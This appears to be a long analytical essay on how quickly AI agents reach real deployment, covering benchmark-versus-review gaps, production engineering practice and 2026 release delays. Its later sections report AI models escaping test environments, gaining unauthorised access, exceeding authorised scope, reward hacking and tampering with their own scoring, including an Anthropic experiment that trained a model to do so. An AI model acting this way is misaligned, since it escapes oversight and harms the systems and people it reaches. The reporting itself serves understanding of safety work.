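METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model predicts 99% success on tasks of up to 35 minutes. If Astra's success rate instead falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's did, it would reach 99% only on tasks of just under a minute or shorter. A retailer could use the agent for very different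 jobs in these two cases, even though its 50% horizon would be the same.

### Tasks that computers can't score

METR's original tasks are easier to score than most office work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with other agents, few limit the resources an agent may use, and few penalize a single mistake. By contrast, a refund agent deals with customers who may be confused or dishonest, and one wrong payment can be costly. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since an agent that can't complete a clean, well-defined task is unlikely to complete a messy version of it, so progress on clean tasks is necessary for wide deployment even if it isn't enough.

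The November update included work that calls for more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct results, which is easier in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If so, agents may soon calculate refunds reliably but take longer to reliably decide whether a customer deserves an exception.

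Data from OpenAI also suggest that agents are improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI published on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only a few months at one company, and staff may give harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, data like these are better evidence of when agents will be useful at work than another doubling of the benchmark.

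### Code that passes tests but not review

In programming, researchers can measure the difference between passing automated tests and producing work that a professional would accept. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's code passes automated tests. In a real project, the code would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide which changes to include.

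METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The agents used five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of them, so some rejections of AI code reflect differences in taste between reviewers.

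To allow for this, METR divided maintainers' acceptance rate for AI changes by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The adjusted gap is the fairer comparison with human programmers. A firm that sent every agent's first attempt to its own reviewers would see a gap closer to 34.9 points.

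Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's standards. Newer models had fewer of the serious faults. The share of acceptable changes hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but more of the rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality, which is usually easier to fix.

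METR doesn't take the gap as proof of a lasting limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a common reason to send a change back. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from automated tests, but this difference mostly disappears when only the best model at each date is counted, so there is no good evidence that the gap is growing.

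Even a gap that stays the same creates work for reviewers. Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems, and a maintainer would keep 36 of those 60 changes. The tests don't identify the other 24, so somebody has to read all 60.

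## Engineering work reported by teams that deploy AI

Many firms deploy AI agents before the agents are reliable enough to run alone, so their engineers build systems around the agents to limit the damage a mistake can do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users and surveyed people who build agents. They focused on the 86 of 306 valid responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

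In the survey, 68% of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. In 74% of surveyed systems, people checked whether the agent's output was correct. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) used a model without training it further, adapting it instead through written instructions called prompts.

These percentages come from small groups because survey respondents could skip questions. Sixty answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about checking. With 31 answers, the true share could be between about 57% and 86% due to sampling error alone.

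### How teams limit the damage

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task, but it can't change the order or choose a different goal.

Short runs also keep errors from building up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds much on it.

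The teams restricted what their agents could change, too:

- Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems writes a report and proposes a fix, and an engineer decides whether to make the change.
- Three teams used a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. One agent that updates old code tests its changes there, and they go into the real code only after automated checks.
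- One team put its own software between the agent and the company's tools, so the agent can use only the functions that the team has chosen to expose.
- One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. The team said this was still difficult, because agents can get around the limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

A retailer could likewise give its refund agent read-only access. The agent could find the order, compare it with the policy and recommend a decision, but an employee would have to send the money.

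Teams often launched inside the company first, where experts can step in and mistakes do less harm. Employees were the main users of 52% of surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Starting with employees doesn't have to delay outside use for long, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams already served outside businesses.

Human checking is practical partly because few of these agents have to answer at once. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewed teams said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. On a phone call, nobody has time to approve each sentence before the customer hears it. The two teams building voice agents were also still working to match the speed of human conversation. A retailer could therefore deploy an agent to handle refund emails well before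 it deploys one to handle refund calls.

Some teams reduce the checking by having a second model rate how likely each answer is to be right. Experts review the doubtful answers and a random sample of the others. Suppose a refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a week and the second model marks 2,000 as doubtful. If staff check those and 5% of the rest, they review 2,400 decisions instead of 10,000. If 1% of the other 8,000 are wrong, the sample will catch only about four of those 80 errors, but staff will notice if the error rate rises sharply. The random sample matters because Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' own confidence ratings were little help in picking out failures, and a second model may have the same weakness.

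### Why checking takes so long

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test cases with known correct answers) of their own. They compared versions of the agent on real users, asked for feedback and monitored the agent at work. Pan and colleagues found that building a benchmark is slow in regulated fields, where little data is public. Two teams needed months to collect and label the data. Other teams' customers had such different tools and requirements that a shared benchmark would have been little use.

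Feedback can also arrive late. A coding agent can run its program and tests within minutes, but the team behind an AI agent for insurance may learn of a mistake only when it costs somebody money or delays a patient's approval. A more capable model might make fewer of these mistakes, but the team would still have to wait for such events to find out whether it did.

### When a better model breaks a working system

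Engineers fit an agent's prompts, tests and surrounding software to the behavior of a particular model. Pan and colleagues report that switching to a newer model can break the agent, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones.

This can happen even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a retailer's old model gets 50 of every 1,000 refund requests wrong, all of them for orders paid for with two cards. The retailer sends every such order to staff, so none of the mistakes reaches a customer. The new model gets only 30 requests wrong, but they are scattered among ordinary orders that nobody checks, so up to 30 mistakes now reach customers. The retailer needs new safeguards before it can benefit from the better model.

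Long prompts make the problem worse. About one in eight surveyed systems had a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words. The interviews suggest that prompts grow this long as teams add rules and exceptions. The team may no longer know which instructions it still needs. An instruction that corrected the old model's excessive caution, for example, might make a less cautious new model approve refunds it should refuse.

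The risk of breakage helps explain why so few teams train models further on their own data. Teams told Pan and colleagues that such training takes a lot of work and that they have to pay to repeat it when the underlying model changes. A prompt may need editing, but a team can try it on the new model the same day. Relying on prompts lets firms reuse more of their integration work, so they have less reason to wait for a better model.

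A benchmark also reduces the work of upgrading to a new model. A team that has spent months collecting cases and correct answers can test the next model on them in hours or days. The 15 teams without a benchmark have to rely on experts and users to find new problems. Building a benchmark may therefore slow a team's first deployment, but it should speed up later ones.

### Who the study missed

Pan and colleagues studied agents that had at least reached a pilot, so their results can't show how many projects failed earlier. They found teams through their professional networks and events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and company policies may have kept some teams from taking part. The teams described their own systems, with no outside audit. Pan and colleagues regard the results as evidence of how teams work, not as lasting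 estimates of how common each practice is.

The study also predates much better models. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and the time horizons METR measures have grown severalfold since then. Teams may already let their agents take more than ten steps.

Whether they do depends partly on why they set the limits. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the limits reflect what models couldn't do. At Surge AI, which built the test environment, they gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The agents had no human help and no limit on the number of steps. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

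Weaker models often failed by misusing the shop's software. One searched for a customer with the ID "gold" instead of customers with gold status. Stronger models were better at this but missed things that a person would infer. For example, GPT-5 had to find support requests that staff should have filed as returns. One customer wanted a refund because her son had used her card without permission, and she mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 read the message but did not infer that she would have to return the goods.

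Errors like this are harder for a firm to contain. A simple rule can reject a search for a customer called "gold", but it can't easily detect that an agent has misunderstood a message. As models improve, automated checks may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, leaving a larger share for people to find. The models in this test are now out of date, though, so the 40% failure rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

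Firms may also keep the limits for organisational reasons. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that even a capable agent isn't ready for use until someone owns it, has approved what it may do, monitors it and can switch back to an earlier version. His employer makes software for assessing this readiness, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But if he is right, a better model won't immediately lead to longer runs. A retailer might buy a model that can handle 50 steps and keep the ten-step limit until the manager responsible for refunds has seen enough evidence to raise it. Pan and colleagues think some human oversight could remain by design, even after models improve.

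### The cost of customisation

Even a reliable system may not be worth customising. Brookings reported that 80% of computer vision tasks are feasible to automate but only 23% are worth automating. This gap comes from a cost model that researchers at MIT and elsewhere developed.

The researchers identified 414 tasks in a US Department of Labor database that computer vision could do, and asked people who did them how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of such a system from the known relationship between a model's accuracy and the data and computing power used to build it. They counted automation as worthwhile if this cost was lower than the pay an employer would save.

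Brookings gives the example of a bakery where checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time. With five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year, the bakery could save about $14,000 a year by automating the checks, far less than the system would cost.

A larger bakery can spread the same cost over more bakers. If a system costs *F* dollars to develop and customise, lasts *T* years and costs *m* dollars a year per worker to run, its yearly cost per worker is:

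*F* / (*N* × *T*) + *m*

Here *N* is the number of workers whose task the system does. Suppose the bakery's system costs $500,000, lasts five years and costs $380 a year per baker to run. For each baker, it saves the employer $2,880 a year, which is 6% of $48,000.

| Who uses the system | Bakers | Yearly cost per baker | Yearly saving per baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small bakery | 5 | $20,380 | $2,880 |
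| A bakery that just breaks even | 40 | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| An industrial bakery | 400 | $630 | $2,880 |
| 1,000 small bakeries sharing a vendor's system | 5,000 | $400 | $2,880 |

Few employers are large enough to pay for such systems on their own. Brookings estimates that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if vendors sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation could be cheaper than labour for up to 88% of vision work, measured by workers' pay.

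But the last row of the table assumes that 1,000 bakeries can use exactly the same system. If the vendor has to adapt it to each bakery's ingredients and lighting, the adaptation cost per bakery doesn't fall as more bakeries sign up. If five bakers use the system for five years, each $10,000 of adaptation adds $400 per baker to the annual cost. Once adaptation costs more than $62,500 per bakery, the system costs more than it saves, however many customers the vendor has.

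General models reduce some of these costs. Brookings argues that customers still need customisation even when a general vision model is available, and the interviews by Pan and colleagues partly support this. Most of those teams no longer had to train a model for their own task, and two said existing models already met their needs. But they still had to connect the agent to the company's systems, write instructions and test whether it worked. In the bakery example, halving the $500,000 cost reduces the number of bakers needed to break even from 40 to 20, but hardly changes how much a vendor can afford to spend on adapting the system to each small bakery.

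The 23% figure may also be too low for language models, because the cost model assumes that AI must match a worker's accuracy and replace the worker on that task. An agent that only drafts decisions for staff can already save labour. Brookings also counts only labour savings, but a firm might use AI to answer customers faster or do work it could not previously afford.

### Engineers who work with customers

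Some AI developers now supply engineers along with their models, as OpenAI did for John Deere. These employees, often called forward-deployed engineers, learn how a customer works and fit the model to its software and routines. Smaller vendors do similar work. One company that Pan and colleagues interviewed writes separate control software for different client environments, and another team adjusts each client's agent by hand in response to feedback.

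A developer would not pay for these engineers if customers could easily integrate its models themselves. Their work is good evidence that integration delays deployment today, but it doesn't show how long this will last. The developer might need engineers only for its first few customers in an industry, then turn what they learn into a standard product. Or its engineers might spend about as many hours on the hundredth retailer as on the first, because every retailer has its own old software and unwritten rules.

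A vendor might hire more engineers because each integration is difficult, or because integrations have become so quick that demand is growing. The total number of engineers can therefore be misleading, and the number of engineer hours per customer would help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a vendor has 100 engineers and each retailer takes one engineer six months. The vendor can serve 200 retailers a year, so it would need 100 years to reach 20,000. If the time per retailer halves every year, it would need about seven years, or about four if it also doubles its staff every year.

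Developers may also place engineers with customers for reasons other than technical work. A large customer may want someone to call when the agent fails, and the developer learns which problems to fix in its next product. Either reason could keep engineers with important customers long after most firms can manage without them. Whether other customers still need engineers depends largely on how much of the technical work AI can do.

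### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

AI can make some engineering work much faster. Bun is a set of tools for building and running programs in JavaScript, a common programming language, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

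Sumner spent three hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. At the busiest point, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong and find out why. Within minutes of the full run starting, some copies used commands that interfered with others' work, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. When copies later wrote long comments to justify poor workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

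Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, gives approximate times for the main stages:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Working out the rules for translation | 3 hours |
| Stopping the agents from interfering with each other | 1 day |
| Translating the code | 2 days |
| Fixing errors that stopped the code from compiling | 12 hours |
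| Getting tests to run on a local machine | 2 days |
| Passing the full set of tests on every platform | 3 days |

Translating the code took about two days, and none of it worked at first. Getting it to compile and pass the tests took more than five days. AI did most of the work in both stages.

The team kept checking the new code after Sumner merged it into the main version of Bun on 14 May 2026. It completed 11 rounds of AI security review and ran automated tests that fed unusual inputs to parts of the program 100 billion times. It found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Rust, part of that line ran in the version developers used for testing but was left out of the version given to users, so the fault appeared only for users.

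The first stable release came on 20 August, 98 days after the merge and 109 days after the work began, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If a human team had taken a year to write the code and the same 98 days to release it, the whole process would have taken 463 days. AI would then have made the coding about 33 times faster but the whole process only about four times faster.

This may understate how much time AI saved. The release also contained many new features, and Bun lists more than 2,900 fixed issues, so the translation might have been ready sooner without that other work. Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June, 45 days after the work began, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". If a human team had taken a year to reach the merge and then the same 34 days to reach first use, the process would have taken about nine times as long.

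Sumner has a stake in the story because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used one of Anthropic's models before its public release. Outside evidence supports parts of his account. Willison inspected Claude Code in July and found that it was running the Rust version. Prisma, which hosts customers' programs, reports that the new version handled memory leaks and connection failures that had caused the company trouble with the old one. Prisma launched a test version of its service on the new Bun before the stable release.

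Bun was unusually well suited to this approach. Gergely thinks a team repeating it needs a motivated engineer who knows the code well, a very strong set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. Bun had about 60,000 tests, which made more than a million checks and worked with either programming language. The old program also defined what the new one should do, so the agents had a clear target.

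A retailer might get a similar speed-up when replacing the software that connects its refund agent to an old payment system, if it has good tests for the old software. It would gain less when deciding which exceptions the agent should allow, because no existing program contains the right answers. The retailer would first have to collect past refund decisions and have experienced staff settle the disputed ones.

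## How long AI developers take to release new models

Jarred Sumner translated Bun with an unreleased Anthropic model. Other programmers had to wait for its release, as a retailer must wait for a new model to use in its refund agent. Developers rarely publish enough dates to show how long these waits last, but OpenAI did for GPT-4. The model finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, a document describing its tests and risks. OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The company spent much of that time testing the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts, and making it refuse dangerous requests.

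### The work between training and release

The end of a model's training is now harder to pinpoint. After the model learns from huge amounts of text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this training and can test one while they continue to train another.

Developers can also go back to a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from an older checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

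Before release, a developer tests whether the model could help someone attack computer systems or make weapons, and whether it stays within the limits people set for it. Internal deployment can reveal problems that these tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that kept working towards its goal where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. The company planned to apply what it learned to later releases.

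The developer then builds safeguards around the model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) and set up monitors that can stop the model mid-task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test with requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The other safeguards could still catch requests that Astra failed to refuse.

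Outside testers check some of this work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by one American and one British government body. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot and found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

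Finally, the developer needs enough computing power to serve customers at a price they will pay. A model may be on sale well before it is cheap enough for routine work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one evaluation, LifeVal, at about a seventh of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). If the same held for refunds, a retailer that couldn't afford GPT-6 Astra would have waited another 75 days for a model as good.

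### Staged releases

Developers can release a model to some customers before others, and hold back some of its functions for longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. OpenAI gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

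Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity, and gives selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards.

Safeguards may interrupt the work of even customers with full access. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might stop legitimate tasks, including long ones and some unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software sends through the API stops. If this happened to one refund request in 1,000, a retailer with 10,000 requests a week would have ten left for staff to finish.

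### Releases and delays in 2026

The table gives the dates of the main releases and delays in 2026. A dash means that no firm date is public.

| Model | First known | Limited access | General access | Delay or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In training in February | METR tested an early version in March | – | Anthropic discarded three days of training |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | System card dated 9 June | – |
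| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR published a measurement in June | – | Before September | – |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Disclosed 14 August | – | None planned | Anthropic kept it internal |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | Planned for the following days | OpenAI delayed it in August |
| Meta's Muse | – | – | – | Meta disclosed a delay in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September | – | Planned for October | OpenAI shelved it in September |
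| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | 13 October, paying customers | Months of delays before the announcement |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | – | 17 November, paying customers | – |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have firm dates for both an announcement and a later release. OpenAI gave Astra to the first outside organisations 27 days after saying that the model might be dangerous. Google began selling Argon widely 13 days after announcing it. Each company had a working model before it told the public, so the time from working model to release was longer than these intervals.

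The 13 days between Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon and its wider release do not include earlier delays. On 30 September, Google offered the model to selected cybersecurity partners and gave no date for a public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google kept testing the model in the meantime, and that free users still had no access after 13 October. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), wrote that the release followed "months of delays" and a change of leadership at Google's AI lab.

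Google's engineers were probably using Argon before it was announced. In Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Google says the model helped its Chrome browser team finish months of restructuring in "weeks". Google made this claim on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, which is hardly enough time for that work. It also reported that engineers using Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes.

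OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the Reuters report, so customers got an improved Astra roughly one or two months later than planned.

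Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. Without knowing the original release date, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the delay lasted days or months.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. This included some of the training of Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

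Concerns about Astra's cyber capabilities also delayed its release. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

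By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had spent the intervening weeks strengthening protections against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports 48% for Sol and again 0% for Astra, apparently from the same kind of test. This is a large improvement, but a limited number of tests can't rule out rare failures.

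OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay the September release.

Pausing training for a month may delay the next model's capabilities by a month, but it doesn't change the release lag, which is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Release lag grows by a month if the developer finishes the model and then spends a month on safeguards. Forecasters who already expect training pauses to slow capability would count those pauses twice if they also added them to release lag.

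### The September pause

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in late September. One of them, which was supposed to be training without internet access, had reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses in the training environment. The agents found some in almost every service that still connected the environment to other systems.

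Training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted less than two weeks, but OpenAI kept a restriction in place. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, explains the company's switch to offline training environments. OpenAI intends to block internet access until it believes its safeguards are good enough. This could slow development long after training resumes, for example if engineers have to build offline copies of websites for models to practise on. The length of a pause may therefore be a poor measure of how much the problem delayed development.

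### Defects in training at Anthropic

Anthropic's biggest interruption in the spring of 2026 started with quality control, because the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. Each environment contains a task and a way to score it. A faulty one might contain an impossible task or reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case.

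In April, Anthropic paused all changes to its main models' training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and approved again before Anthropic put it back into training.

Anthropic doesn't say how much the freeze delayed any model's release. Training could have continued with the existing environments during the freeze, and the repairs may have saved time later. For example, if a month of repairs prevented a fault that would have forced the company to discard two weeks of training, the company would have recovered half the time it spent on them.

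Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Customers may therefore have waited longer for new features even when the models were not late.

More interruptions followed in the summer, after Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, reinforcement learning in the riskier environments. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

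### Faults that lead to dangerous behavior

The delays at both companies had three main causes:

- Anthropic's April freeze dealt largely with ordinary defects, such as broken tasks, wrong settings and messy code.
- OpenAI delayed Astra in August because the model had a dangerous capability, even though it was working as intended.
- OpenAI's September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed behavior outside the limits that people had set.

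Anthropic has evidence that defects can also cause forbidden behavior. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. They then put it in simulated situations, some based on the summer's incidents, where another AI model produced the results of its actions. The trained model would attack other systems and interfere with its own scoring to succeed at its task. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

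The experiment used a far higher concentration of faulty environments than normal training does, so it doesn't show that a few faults are enough to make a model dangerous. Anthropic doesn't think cheating during training was the only cause of its incidents. But the experiment suggests that time spent repairing environments can prevent a longer delay later.

It also matters whether each kind of delay will recur. Delays for safeguards may get shorter, because safeguards for a dangerous capability are partly reusable. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in February 2026 and improved its safeguards with each later launch. Astra needed a special effort in August because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level too. Yet *OpenAI launches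 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it became available in ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex and the API on the same day. OpenAI may have needed much less time for the second model at this level.

InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI expanded its monitoring for this reason. A developer might therefore face a long delay each time a model crosses a new capability threshold, and shorter delays in between.

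Forbidden behavior is less predictable, because a developer can't prepare for a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behavior behind the incidents. Each new test takes some time, though the company can automate many of them and run them on every later model.

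Human review of training environments could become the slowest step. If monitors flag 10% of environments, a developer that goes from creating 1,000 a month to 10,000 will need people to review 1,000 a month instead of 100, unless the monitors become more accurate. Hurrying these reviews also has risks. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

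### Commercial pressure

A developer loses sales while it waits, and customers who switch to a rival may not come back. If it considered only its own finances, it would delay a release by a week when:

*q* × *L* > *R*

Here *q* is how much the extra week of work reduces the chance of a serious incident, *L* is what the incident would cost the developer, and *R* is the profit the developer loses by waiting. If waiting costs the developer $100 million and reduces the chance of an incident by one percentage point, the developer benefits from waiting only if an incident would cost it more than $10 billion.

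The developer might not pay for all the damage. Suppose an incident would do $20 billion of damage and the developer would pay $5 billion of it. The week of work would cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of expected damage, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would release the model without waiting. Strong competition makes this problem worse by raising *R*, while liability for damage reduces it by raising *L*.

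Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that the company removed this commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic argued in the new policy that a pause by one developer may do little good if its rivals carry on. It now distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from an industry-wide agreement to slow down, which it says it wants as soon as possible.

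Competition did not prevent the delays of 2026. Anthropic paused some of its training a few months after it withdrew the promise, and OpenAI held back its most capable model while rivals were selling theirs. A developer can also lose customers and attract legislators' attention after a serious incident, so delays are sometimes in its commercial interest. But the 2026 delays were partial and mostly lasted weeks. They show that developers will accept short delays, but are little evidence of whether any developer would hold back a leading model for a year while a rival sold an equally good one.

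### Company frameworks and legal duties

AI companies' safety frameworks set conditions for releasing a model, but the company usually decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, both during development and before release. OpenAI judged both that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI can also change the conditions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, two weeks before it declared Astra ready.

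It is reasonable to revise rules after an incident exposes their weaknesses, and OpenAI did add safeguards. Even so, a forecaster can't tell from a framework how long the next release will take. The framework may require sufficient safeguards, but how long that takes depends on what the company considers sufficient at the time.

Legal duties are firmer, but they mostly concern documents and risk management. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

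Under the Californian and EU rules, a developer can release a language model without a regulator's permission, whereas Waymo needed permission before expanding in California. A developer can write the required documents while it finishes testing, so the paperwork need not delay the release. The rules could cause a longer delay if the evaluations uncovered a serious risk, or if European regulators used their power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

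Developers have built some of these duties into their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers safety measures, model reports, incident reporting and advice from outside experts. Governments also have informal influence. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra.

### Whether release lag is growing

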